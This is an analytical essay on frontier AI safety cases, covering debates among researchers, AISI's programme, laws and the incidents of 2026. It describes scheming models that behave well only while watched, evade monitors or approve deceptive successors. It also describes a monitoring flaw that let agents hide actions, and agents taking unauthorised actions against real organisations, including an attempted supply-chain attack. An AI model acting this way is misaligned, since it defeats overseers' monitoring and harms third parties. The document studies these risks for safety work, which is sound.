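Developers might use earlier AI systems to speed up the research. Greenblatt estimated, optimistically, that this could add the equivalent of about six years of work. But about five of those years would come from systems that make research ten times as fast, and developers would need a strong safety case that those systems were not sabotaging the research before they could rely on them.

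Clymer thinks a chain of AI systems could get further. Developers would start with a system they trusted on a limited range of tasks because it had behaved well on similar ones. That system would help them build a more capable one and judge whether it was safe, and each new system would do the same until the last was superintelligent. People would not need to understand the last system if they had good reason to trust the first and each one had judged its successor correctly.

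He thinks this could make developers more than 90 per cent confident that a superintelligent system was safe. If there were ten handovers and each had a 99 per cent chance of going well, the chance of all ten going well would be about 90 per cent (0.99 to the power of ten). Keeping the total chance of failure below 0.25 per cent would require each handover to have about a 99.975 per cent chance of going well. The calculation also treats the handovers as independent risks. If the first system is deceptive, it could approve a deceptive successor, and nothing after that would be useful as evidence.

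Clymer accepts that the argument would not soon provide the level of assurance that superintelligence would warrant. He did not expect companies to provide high assurance against extinction from such systems for at least five years. Greenblatt also does not expect a strong safety case soon for the most dangerous systems, so the two disagree less than their tones suggest.

### Starting with rough versions

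Companies could start with weak safety cases even if strong ones are years away. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends developing safety practices the way technology companies develop products, by releasing an early version, finding the problems and improving it. His main example is the "if-then commitment", in which a company promises particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular level of capability.

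Karnofsky thinks mature risk management could take decades. American nuclear engineers can quantify risks partly because they focus on a limited set of accidents, those that could damage the reactor core and release radiation. To assess whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, developers need to know which people it could help, with which weapons and at which steps, for models that do not exist yet. They may not be able to get good answers until models clearly pose the danger.

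He therefore asks critics to spend less time on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their practices, and whether they list the open questions and eventually resolve them.

Anthropic's pilot is a fair example of what writing a safety case can achieve. By trying to write one for a real model, the team found out that its three-part argument didn't work. Bowman advised other developers who want to write good safety cases in a year or two to attempt acceptable ones now.

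But a company can only improve in this way if it learns when it was wrong. It can test a claim that monitoring will catch a certain kind of sabotage, for example by staging some, but it can't repeatedly test whether a superintelligent system will take over. Clymer gave Wehner this reason to doubt even a safety case that experts agreed was sound. Near misses may give some warning, as they did at OpenAI in 2026, although Hugging Face suffered some of the harm in that case.

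Companies can also revise their practices for the worse. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Counting revisions would give Anthropic credit for this change. Karnofsky's other test, whether a company resolves the questions it has listed, is better because it requires some progress.

### Accidents and adversaries

Shlegeris objects to comparing AI with aircraft and nuclear plants. He argues that safety engineering mainly deals with accidents in complicated systems, whereas the risks that AI companies want to address with safety cases come from adversaries, either people who misuse the model or the model itself.

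The difference affects how engineers can combine evidence. If a chemical plant has two relief valves that each fail once in 100 times for unrelated reasons, both should fail together about once in 10,000 times. If an AI company has two monitors that each miss one harmful action in 100, multiplying the two figures would badly understate the chance that both miss a harmful action, because a model that knew how the monitors worked could choose one that neither would catch. A scheming model, unlike a corroding valve, might also behave well only while it thinks someone is watching.

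Shlegeris also thinks AI systems pose a different kind of engineering problem from airliners. An airliner has a huge number of parts, most of which engineers understand and can test separately. An AI system may have only a few parts, but the most important one is a model whose workings nobody understands in detail. Another participant in the discussion compared the problem to guarding against a dishonest employee.

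Another researcher replied that strong safety cases for AI systems that might be adversaries are hard to make because people don't yet have the skill, and that gaining it has always been a central aim of alignment research. On this view, the comparison with aircraft is useful for showing how much less evidence of safety AI developers have, but not for working out how to get more.

Others replied that the case for safety cases does not depend on a comparison with other high-stakes industries. They argued that if companies had to show that risks were acceptably low, they would have a reason to fund more safety research and less reason to race each other. Shlegeris answered that supporters should then stop describing safety cases as standard practice in high-stakes industries, because as far as he knew, the ones that deal with adversaries do not work this way. This seems right, but it does not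 address the argument about incentives.

Engineers have also tried to adapt the method to deliberate attacks by writing "security assurance cases." Shlegeris cites a review of this work by Alexander and colleagues, but considers the approach experimental and says people don't generally recommend it. Still, it suggests that a safety case for deliberate attacks would need to specify an attacker in its claim and use evidence from people trying to break the safeguards, since past failure rates are of little use in predicting a new attack. Clymer and his colleagues did this in their example about misuse, which specifies a novice with less than $30,000 and uses a red team to estimate how long the safeguards would delay such an attacker.

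This is harder when the model is the attacker, because nobody can give it a budget of $30,000, and it may hide what it can do. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its training environment and reach the internet. These models may find weaknesses that human testers would miss, but if a model wanted to escape later, it would have a reason not to report the best route.

A safety case can also depend on monitoring that has flaws its writers don't know about. In October 2026, METR and Redwood described a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If a safety case had claimed that OpenAI would detect sabotage, that claim could have been false even though the monitoring records showed no problems.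 OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not verified this.

Shlegeris later conceded that he had assumed developers must treat AI systems as adversaries. In theory, a developer could first argue that its model is not an adversary. The debate sketch attempts something like this by arguing that training makes an AI agent honest. If such an argument succeeded, methods designed for accidents would suit the model much better, though the developer would still have to consider human attackers. Nobody can make that argument convincingly yet, so the objection still applies to the cases that matter most.

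### Political will and the pauses of 2026

Shlegeris also thinks AI safety researchers spend far too much time on plans that require companies or governments to make serious sacrifices. Company employees have a reason not to say how little delay their employers would tolerate, because it would make the employers look reckless. Outsiders are wary of discussing measures that demand little of companies, in case companies then feel free to do no more. As a result, he says, people put more work into safety cases than the chance of anyone using them justifies.

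*Ten people on the inside* asks researchers to plan for a company where only ten people take the risk of misaligned AI seriously. Those ten would get little use from a safety case whose conclusion was "do not release", because nobody senior would act on it. They might achieve more with a cheap monitor that doesn't delay anything. Greenblatt similarly worries that a test designed for a safety case can reassure people without making anyone safer, if the company would cite a good result but ignore a bad one.

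*Best practices already exist*, a 2026 post, replies that people can build political will. Companies have declined to adopt many known measures, and trying them would show whether they are enough. Properly written safety cases, for instance, could reveal when current methods start to fail. Shlegeris could answer that nobody will write them properly without political will. Some supporters of safety cases would start with current models, for which they think a case is easy to make, so that people come to expect one. A company that couldn't provide a case for a later, more dangerous model would then have to explain why.

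A law would not remove the problem of political pressure. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that a regulator who decides what counts as an adequate safety case has a lot of freedom, so politicians could press the regulator to approve a weak one in the national interest. This would be harder if the law listed specific measures. Another participant replied that the same objection applies to any flexible regulation. That is true, but safety cases are unusually flexible.

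Clymer told Wehner that Americans associate safety cases with slow reviews, hundreds of pages and European regulation, and that advocates in the United States should use a term like "risk assessments" instead. Eight months after Wehner published this, OpenAI put "safety cases" in the title of its guidelines. The term was evidently less off-putting to an American company than Clymer had feared, though he was mainly talking about policymakers.

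Regulation also had more support in 2026 than a reader of Shlegeris might have expected. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company would push for mandatory national safety requirements. But a company's support for a law is much weaker evidence than a law, and requirements based on a model's capabilities don't have to include a safety case.

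Greenblatt's predictions about pauses are harder to assess. He thought no leading company was likely to pause on its own just because it could not make a high-assurance safety case. A company that paused for long would lose its place at the frontier. He also thought a company more responsible than its rivals often shouldn't pause, because it could use its position to reduce the risks from those rivals.

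The training pauses of 2026 and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra are weaker evidence against Greenblatt than they seem, because he had allowed for much of this. OpenAI says its new requirements slow down its releases, but Greenblatt expected companies to spend a small amount of time on delays for safety. He also thought some would hold back if someone caught a model misbehaving in a clear and serious way. OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks and followed incidents of roughly that sort. The cancelled release is somewhat more surprising, because it followed poor results in the company's own tests.

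Greenblatt's prediction was also about AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, and about pauses of many years. The events of 2026 show that a company will accept short delays after its models visibly cause trouble. A better test of his view would be a company that had no such incident but stopped because its reviewers did not find the safety case convincing.

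## Community and institutional reasons for uneven adoption

A few organisations have written most of the safety case sketches, although everyone in AI safety can read the arguments about them. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt observed that the idea of safety cases was popular in "some parts" of the community. Where the idea is popular may depend more on people's training, their employers and the law than on the arguments.

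### Why safety cases and not another technique

In an online discussion, an engineer with ten years in oil and gas asked why AI safety researchers had taken up safety cases when ISO 31010, an international risk assessment standard, lists 30 techniques. The engineer guessed that safety cases appealed because they consist of text, are easy to understand and don't require concepts such as hazards and consequences. Perhaps somebody suggested them and the rest of the field went along.

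One reply was that a safety case is a framework that can include results from other techniques. It allows many kinds of evidence, aims to reach a conclusion about overall risk, and requires less understanding of how the system works. The engineer accepted most of this but pointed out that other techniques also estimate overall risk. For example, engineers routinely have to show that the risk of a death is below one in 10,000 and that reducing it further would be impractical.

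Another participant objected that most of the 30 techniques do a different job. Brainstorming can help people find hazards, but it can't establish that a plant is safe. The engineer agreed and added that a safety case might be only as good as the techniques that produced its evidence.

Safety cases don't compete with most other assurance methods, but a researcher can start writing one without knowing any of those methods. That could explain why, as engineers at York found, many AI papers on safety cases lack a systematic search for hazards. Another possible explanation is that hazards are hard to list for a general-purpose model, which would affect experienced engineers as much as newcomers.

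The engineer had also never heard safety cases mentioned at work, although British offshore operators have needed them since the Piper Alpha inquiry. It is unclear from the comment where the engineer worked. Still, the comment suggests that hiring engineers would not by itself bring the method into AI, since engineers from countries or industries with prescriptive rules may know little about it.

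### How AI safety researchers train and publish

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues examined how people concerned about existential risk from AI formed a community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They traced the community's main ideas to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future) and the study of existential risk.

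The study begins with a hypothetical computer science student who joins a reading group, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers posted online. Somebody could do all this for years without meeting an assurance engineer. The example illustrates a common path but doesn't measure how many people take it. The study also appeared before most of the safety case sketches, so it bears on them only indirectly.

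*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a self-described ethnography, highlights the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation. It proposes a code under which researchers would share their materials and disclose red-teaming results so that outsiders could check their claims. Reliance on reputation could explain why safety cases spread quickly once a few well-known people recommended them. But it would have helped any idea they recommended, so it doesn't explain why they chose safety cases.

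The community also trains many of its own newcomers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. A student on such a programme is likely to learn about assurance only if a mentor knows about it.

Researchers have practical reasons for avoiding journals and conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considered a very long time in frontier AI. David Krueger, a professor who co-wrote the March 2024 proposal with Clymer, has listed the reasons non-academic researchers gave him. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy.

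The AI Alignment Forum, where many AI safety researchers publish, requires new members to earn the trust of existing ones, and its moderators don't consider professional work on alignment enough for membership. Even an experienced nuclear safety engineer would presumably have to start by posting on LessWrong.

According to Transformer, some researchers in language processing say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings of models, rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with academic venues. The reader who complained about missing literature in the 2024 safety case paper made much the same objection. Similar complaints in two unrelated areas suggest that AI safety researchers tend to overlook existing work in general, not just in engineering.

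Transformer's account is based on interviews, so it is better evidence of what researchers say about their field than of how common each habit is. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders of AI safety, so the outlet's financial interest would, if anything, discourage this criticism.

### What the collaboration figures can show

Few people belong to both AI safety and safety engineering, but the available figures are about collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics, a field concerned mainly with present harms such as bias. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Their collaboration network contains the 4,564 authors who wrote at least two of these papers.

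In one study of AI safety and AI ethics research, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. The fields are similar in size, so the figure would have been roughly half if people had chosen their co-authors at random. Calculated separately, the share was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the combined figure because each cross-field collaboration counts in both fields' totals.

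These three figures are consistent if every collaboration is within safety, within ethics or between the two. For example, 100 collaborations within safety, 77 within ethics and 36 between them would give almost exactly the same percentages. But 51 per cent of the authors in the network had worked on both subjects, and the calculation seems to have either left them out or assigned each to one side. If it left them out, it removed the people most likely to connect the fields before measuring how separate the fields were.

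The "bridge" authors between safety and ethics are mostly very well-connected people who would link almost any two groups in the network. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two fields, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. The 58 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that the connection between the fields is fragile.

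A more robust result is that 16.9 per cent of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other through five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled. The two groups seem somewhat separate, but less so than the headline figure implies.

The study doesn't measure collaboration with assurance engineers. It covers conferences on machine learning, language processing, and the ethics and security of AI, so an engineer who publishes at aviation or nuclear conferences wouldn't appear. It also leaves out preprints, which is how most of the frontier AI safety case papers first appeared. The study supports an analogy at most. If AI safety researchers seldom work with researchers from a neighbouring field who attend the same conferences, they probably work even less with assurance engineers, who mostly publish elsewhere.

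By contrast, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) concludes that AI safety naturally extends older safety engineering, because both fields try to make systems reliable, predictable and resistant to attack. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and found 383 papers on AI safety. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers.

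The two fields can share problems without sharing methods or people, though. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of general methods left out the forums and most preprints, and therefore much of the work by the people who later wrote safety case sketches. It also excluded papers that were too specific to one application. This was sensible given the review's purpose, but it would remove a lot of assurance research, because a safety case concerns a particular system in a particular setting.

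How widely AI safety researchers seem to use safety cases also depends on who counts as an AI safety researcher. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining AI safety simply as any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and find this in tension with how AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. By that definition, the York engineers have been doing AI safety for years.

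A more direct study would check how many people who have written papers on frontier AI safety cases have also published at safety engineering conferences, which of them have co-written papers with engineers, and which engineering work they cite. The study would be fairly small, because the literature is small, and it would have to include preprints.

### AISI's programme

AISI's decision to sponsor the work is better documented. The institute announced its plans in August 2024, five months after Clymer and colleagues' proposal and two months before Buhl and colleagues'. The companies already knew of the idea. AISI noted that Anthropic had mentioned "affirmative cases" and that Google DeepMind's policy included a "safety case with red team validation".

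Since inability arguments would stop working as models improved, AISI wanted to find out which other arguments would work, long before anybody had to rely on them. It expected the first safety case sketches to inspire little confidence.

AISI wanted safety case sketches to be detailed even where the writers had to guess. A sketch about control, for instance, should specify whether the red team can keep trying new ways around the safeguards. Otherwise, two readers can agree with the argument while imagining quite different tests. AISI accepted that guessed details would make a sketch less widely applicable, and thought a mixture of sketches and general templates would be best.

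The institute also saw disagreement among researchers as a reason to begin, because publishing a safety case sketch would let them argue about a specific claim. They disagreed about whether models would try to subvert safety measures and whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

AISI arranged collaborations with Apollo Research on tests that use interpretability, Redwood Research on control, and the Centre for the Governance of AI on types of evidence. It was also working with two unnamed frontier AI companies, and with another organisation on automating AI safety. It said it was talking to researchers in system safety, but all three partners it named came from AI safety or AI governance.

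The institute recruited in the same order. Although it took its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard, it began by hiring machine-learning research scientists to work on the strategy, structure and details of the sketches, and planned to add people for the social and organisational side later. This is some of the best direct evidence that researchers' training affected the work.

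When AISI introduced the cyber template in November 2024, it said that a full safety case would also have to argue, for example, that the organisation had an appropriate safety culture and that staff had the right training. It promised further research on what full cases would need. In December 2025, AISI's research page listed five safety case papers, from December 2024 to June 2025, none of which was mainly about culture or training.

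The five papers still make up a large share of the field's output. AISI's page includes four of the six sketches that Feakins and colleagues list, and Apollo, one of AISI's partners, worked on a fifth.

AISI's blog has three posts labelled "Safety Cases", from August 2024, November 2024 and February 2025. None of the roughly 70 later posts, up to 26 October 2026, visibly carries the label. The labels don't capture all of its work on safety cases, because some posts have no label and the post on the misuse example appears under "Red Team". Even so, most of the later posts are about testing models, monitoring them and securing the tests.

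Some of the work on safety cases turned into research funding. Pfau's team was using safety cases to find research problems, and he said in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that the team planned to fund as many attempts on each problem as possible. In February 2026, AISI announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The total funding available had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

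That money funds alignment research, and a grantee can do useful work on one small problem without ever seeing a safety case. The programme may help make complete safety cases possible by supplying evidence they would need, but it does less to train people to write or review them. AISI's *The Alignment Project* says the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

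### What laws and standards ask for

Companies began publishing frontier safety frameworks before any law required them to. METR counts 16 companies that agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish one and four that joined later, though only 12 had done so by December 2025.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, mostly builds on that practice. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, to publish a report with each new frontier model, and to tell the state about serious incidents. The state can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, but the law doesn't require an official to accept a developer's safety argument before a release. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so it could have influenced companies in 2026 only if they were preparing for it.

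The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a safety case. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a report on each model that could pose systemic risks. The report must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, so it resembles a safety case in having a claim, an argument and a scope.

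The company sends the report to the EU's AI Office, which can ask for more information. The AI Act also allows the European Commission to restrict or withdraw a model. This oversight is the closest AI has to the regulators that review safety cases in older industries. However, the Code doesn't require a case in CAE or GSN, and the company doesn't need the office's approval before release. Companies don't normally have to publish these reports in full, so some may have written something close to a safety case that outsiders haven't seen.

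The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and the assessments OpenAI agreed to under it do not have to include a safety case.

Standards could require more than the law does, as they do in railway signalling. In November 2026, OpenAI called for common industry standards. A month earlier, in the announcement of *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, AISI said it would work with industry and others to develop the practices that companies most urgently need. Neither proposal is a standard that a reviewer could apply to a safety case. Even with such a standard, the shortage of reviewers that Buhl and colleagues described would remain.

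### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can be compared because they predict different patterns of adoption. For example, if the main cause is how AI safety researchers train and publish, adoption should be similar in Britain and the United States, since the same community works in London and around San Francisco.

| Possible cause | Britain and the US | Organisations | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
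| Training and publishing habits | Little difference | Groups that hire from machine learning and publish online behave alike | Slow change as people with other training join |
| Britain's experience with safety cases | Britain ahead | British groups lead, with or without AISI | No sudden change |
| AISI's sponsorship | Britain ahead | AISI and its partners lead, including American partners | A rise after August 2024 and a fall when AISI turns to other work |
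| Legal requirements | Depends on where each law applies | Companies under the same law behave alike | A change around the date a law takes effect |
| Serious incidents | No difference | Affected organisations change first | A change after July 2026 |

The comparison covers only about a dozen organisations, many of which work together, and several of these causes were present at once. It can rule out some simple explanations but can't measure how much each cause contributed.

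### Britain and the United States

Britain seems to be ahead on safety cases. AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote or sponsored much of the early work, and York has its own line of research on AI. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, made the clearest promise to base releases on safety cases. Two American companies, Meta and xAI, have shown no sign of writing any.

Britain's experience with safety cases and AISI's sponsorship would both lead to more adoption in Britain, so comparing countries can't show which matters more. Redwood Research is based in California but worked with AISI on the safety case sketch about control and the example safety case about misuse, which sponsorship explains better than nationality does.

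Sponsorship is only part of the explanation. Before AISI's programme began, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written safety cases or something similar into their policies, and Clymer and colleagues had published their proposal. The York engineers were working on safety cases for machine learning well before the institute existed. Britain's long experience with safety cases probably made it easier for AISI to find the method and take it seriously. The institute's staff and partnerships account for many of the sketches that followed.

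Anthropic fits neither explanation well. It is an American company that published its own sketches and then spent six months on a real sabotage report. It may have been one of AISI's two unnamed partners, but its interest predates any such partnership. The decisions of a few people inside the company may explain that interest better than anything about its country.

### Groups with similar staff

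Training does not seem to be the main cause of uneven adoption, because groups with similar staff have done different work. METR and AISI both employ many people with a technical background in AI, and Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies. AISI sponsored a series of safety case sketches, while METR is better known for evaluating models, reviewing companies' documents and writing its own risk report.

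Staff at Redwood disagree about safety case sketches. Some have worked on them, while Greenblatt and Shlegeris argued that the field was giving them too much attention. Both sides belong to the same community and publish in the same places, so community and publication venue can't explain the disagreement.

Training and publishing habits better explain what the sketches look like. A writer trained in machine learning is likely to begin with capability tests and may not think to keep a hazard log. If the writer then posts the paper online and discusses it with colleagues, an engineer may not see it until others have copied its structure. Most of the faults that the York engineers found fit this pattern, but some may have another cause, because AISI deliberately wrote partial sketches and said that organisational arguments would come later.

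### The rise in 2024 and the quieter period after it

The timing of the sketches closely fits AISI's programme. All six sketches on Feakins and colleagues' list appeared after the programme was announced, and AISI's own series ended in June 2025. The community's habits give no reason to expect the number of sketches to rise and fall within a year.

One of two other explanations is that the sketches depended on a small group of authors who later turned to other problems. This explanation is almost impossible to separate from AISI's influence, because AISI employed some of them, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving.

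The other explanation is that researchers ran out of easy sketches to write. By mid-2025 they had covered inability, control, misuse and one approach to alignment. The next step was to find evidence for the claims they had left unsupported, which is slower work and produces papers that aren't titled as safety cases. Pfau's talk and AISI's later funding of alignment research both support this reading.

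### Companies under the same laws

The differences among large American companies can't be due to the law, because California's requirements apply to all of them. Anthropic had worked on something close to safety cases for years before those requirements existed, while xAI has shown nothing similar since they took effect.

The absence of a stronger law better explains how far companies have gone in adopting safety cases. Unlike a British offshore operator, an AI company that fails to write a convincing safety case can publish a framework and a report and go ahead anyway. Weak political will, which Shlegeris and Greenblatt emphasise, would have the same effect, and it may also be why there is no stronger law.

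Existing laws may lead companies to write other documents instead of safety cases, since a company that already has to write one set of documents has a reason not to add another. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 was a response to new legal requirements. Anthropic replaced its promise of affirmative cases with Risk Reports in February 2026, a month after California's law took effect. But the timing may be a coincidence, because Greenblatt had argued for risk reports on their merits well before then, and Anthropic had used the name for its pilot in 2025.

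### Before and after the incidents of 2026

OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases in September 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack and a second incident. The guidelines concentrate on training, as one would expect if the incidents prompted them.

Political pressure would have produced nearly the same timing as the incidents, because OpenAI signed the White House accord in the same week that it published the guidelines. Meta and xAI also signed the accord, so if it had been the main cause, they should have moved in the same direction. Neither has publicly done so. This is only weak evidence for the incidents as the explanation, because two months is a short time and either company could be working in private.

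In 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing in a cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI published an incident report, described changes to the security of its tests, and investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. AISI's public summaries of this work don't mention safety cases.

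An incident therefore doesn't seem enough to make an organisation adopt safety cases, even one that has sponsored research on them. AISI doesn't release models, so it has no release to justify. But it runs dangerous tests and could write a safety case for its test environment. The top claim might be that no agent can act on a real system during an evaluation, and the recent incident would be the first defeater.
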